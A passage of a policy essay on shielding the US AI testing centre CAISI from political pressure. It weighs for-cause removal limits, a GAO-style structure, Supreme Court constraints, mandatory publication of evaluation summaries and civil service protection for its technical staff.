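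Fixed terms do not help much if a president can ignore them. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics about two months into a five-year term. That August he dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics hours after her bureau reported weak job growth. Neither her four-year term nor her Senate confirmation protected her. But the figures were already public, and the bureau kept publishing them after she left.

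Congress could allow the president or the Commerce Secretary to dismiss CAISI's director only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty, but courts might strike down that protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar one for the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although that official had far more power than a director within NIST who only tests and reports.

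The Government Accountability Office has stronger protection. Its head serves a single 15-year term. A commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates, the president nominates one and the Senate confirms the nominee. Only Congress can remove the head, and only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect. A testing office set up the same way could publish findings that embarrassed the president. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the executive's functions. So the office could test AI models and report on them, but another agency would have to license evaluators or restrict a release.

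A duty to publish would be easier to pass and harder to evade unnoticed. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release, whether the model was American or foreign. The centre could leave out classified details, but it would have to state how many reports it had withheld in full. If that number rose sharply after a change of director, Congress could ask the centre why.

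This would not stop a superior from influencing a test before the staff had written anything down. Civil service protection matters more there, because a career scientist who refuses to change a result needs to know she can contest her dismissal. In January 2025, Trump ordered that career staff in posts that influence policy lose most of that protection. Congress could exempt CAISI's technical staff, since measuring what a model can do is not making policy about it.
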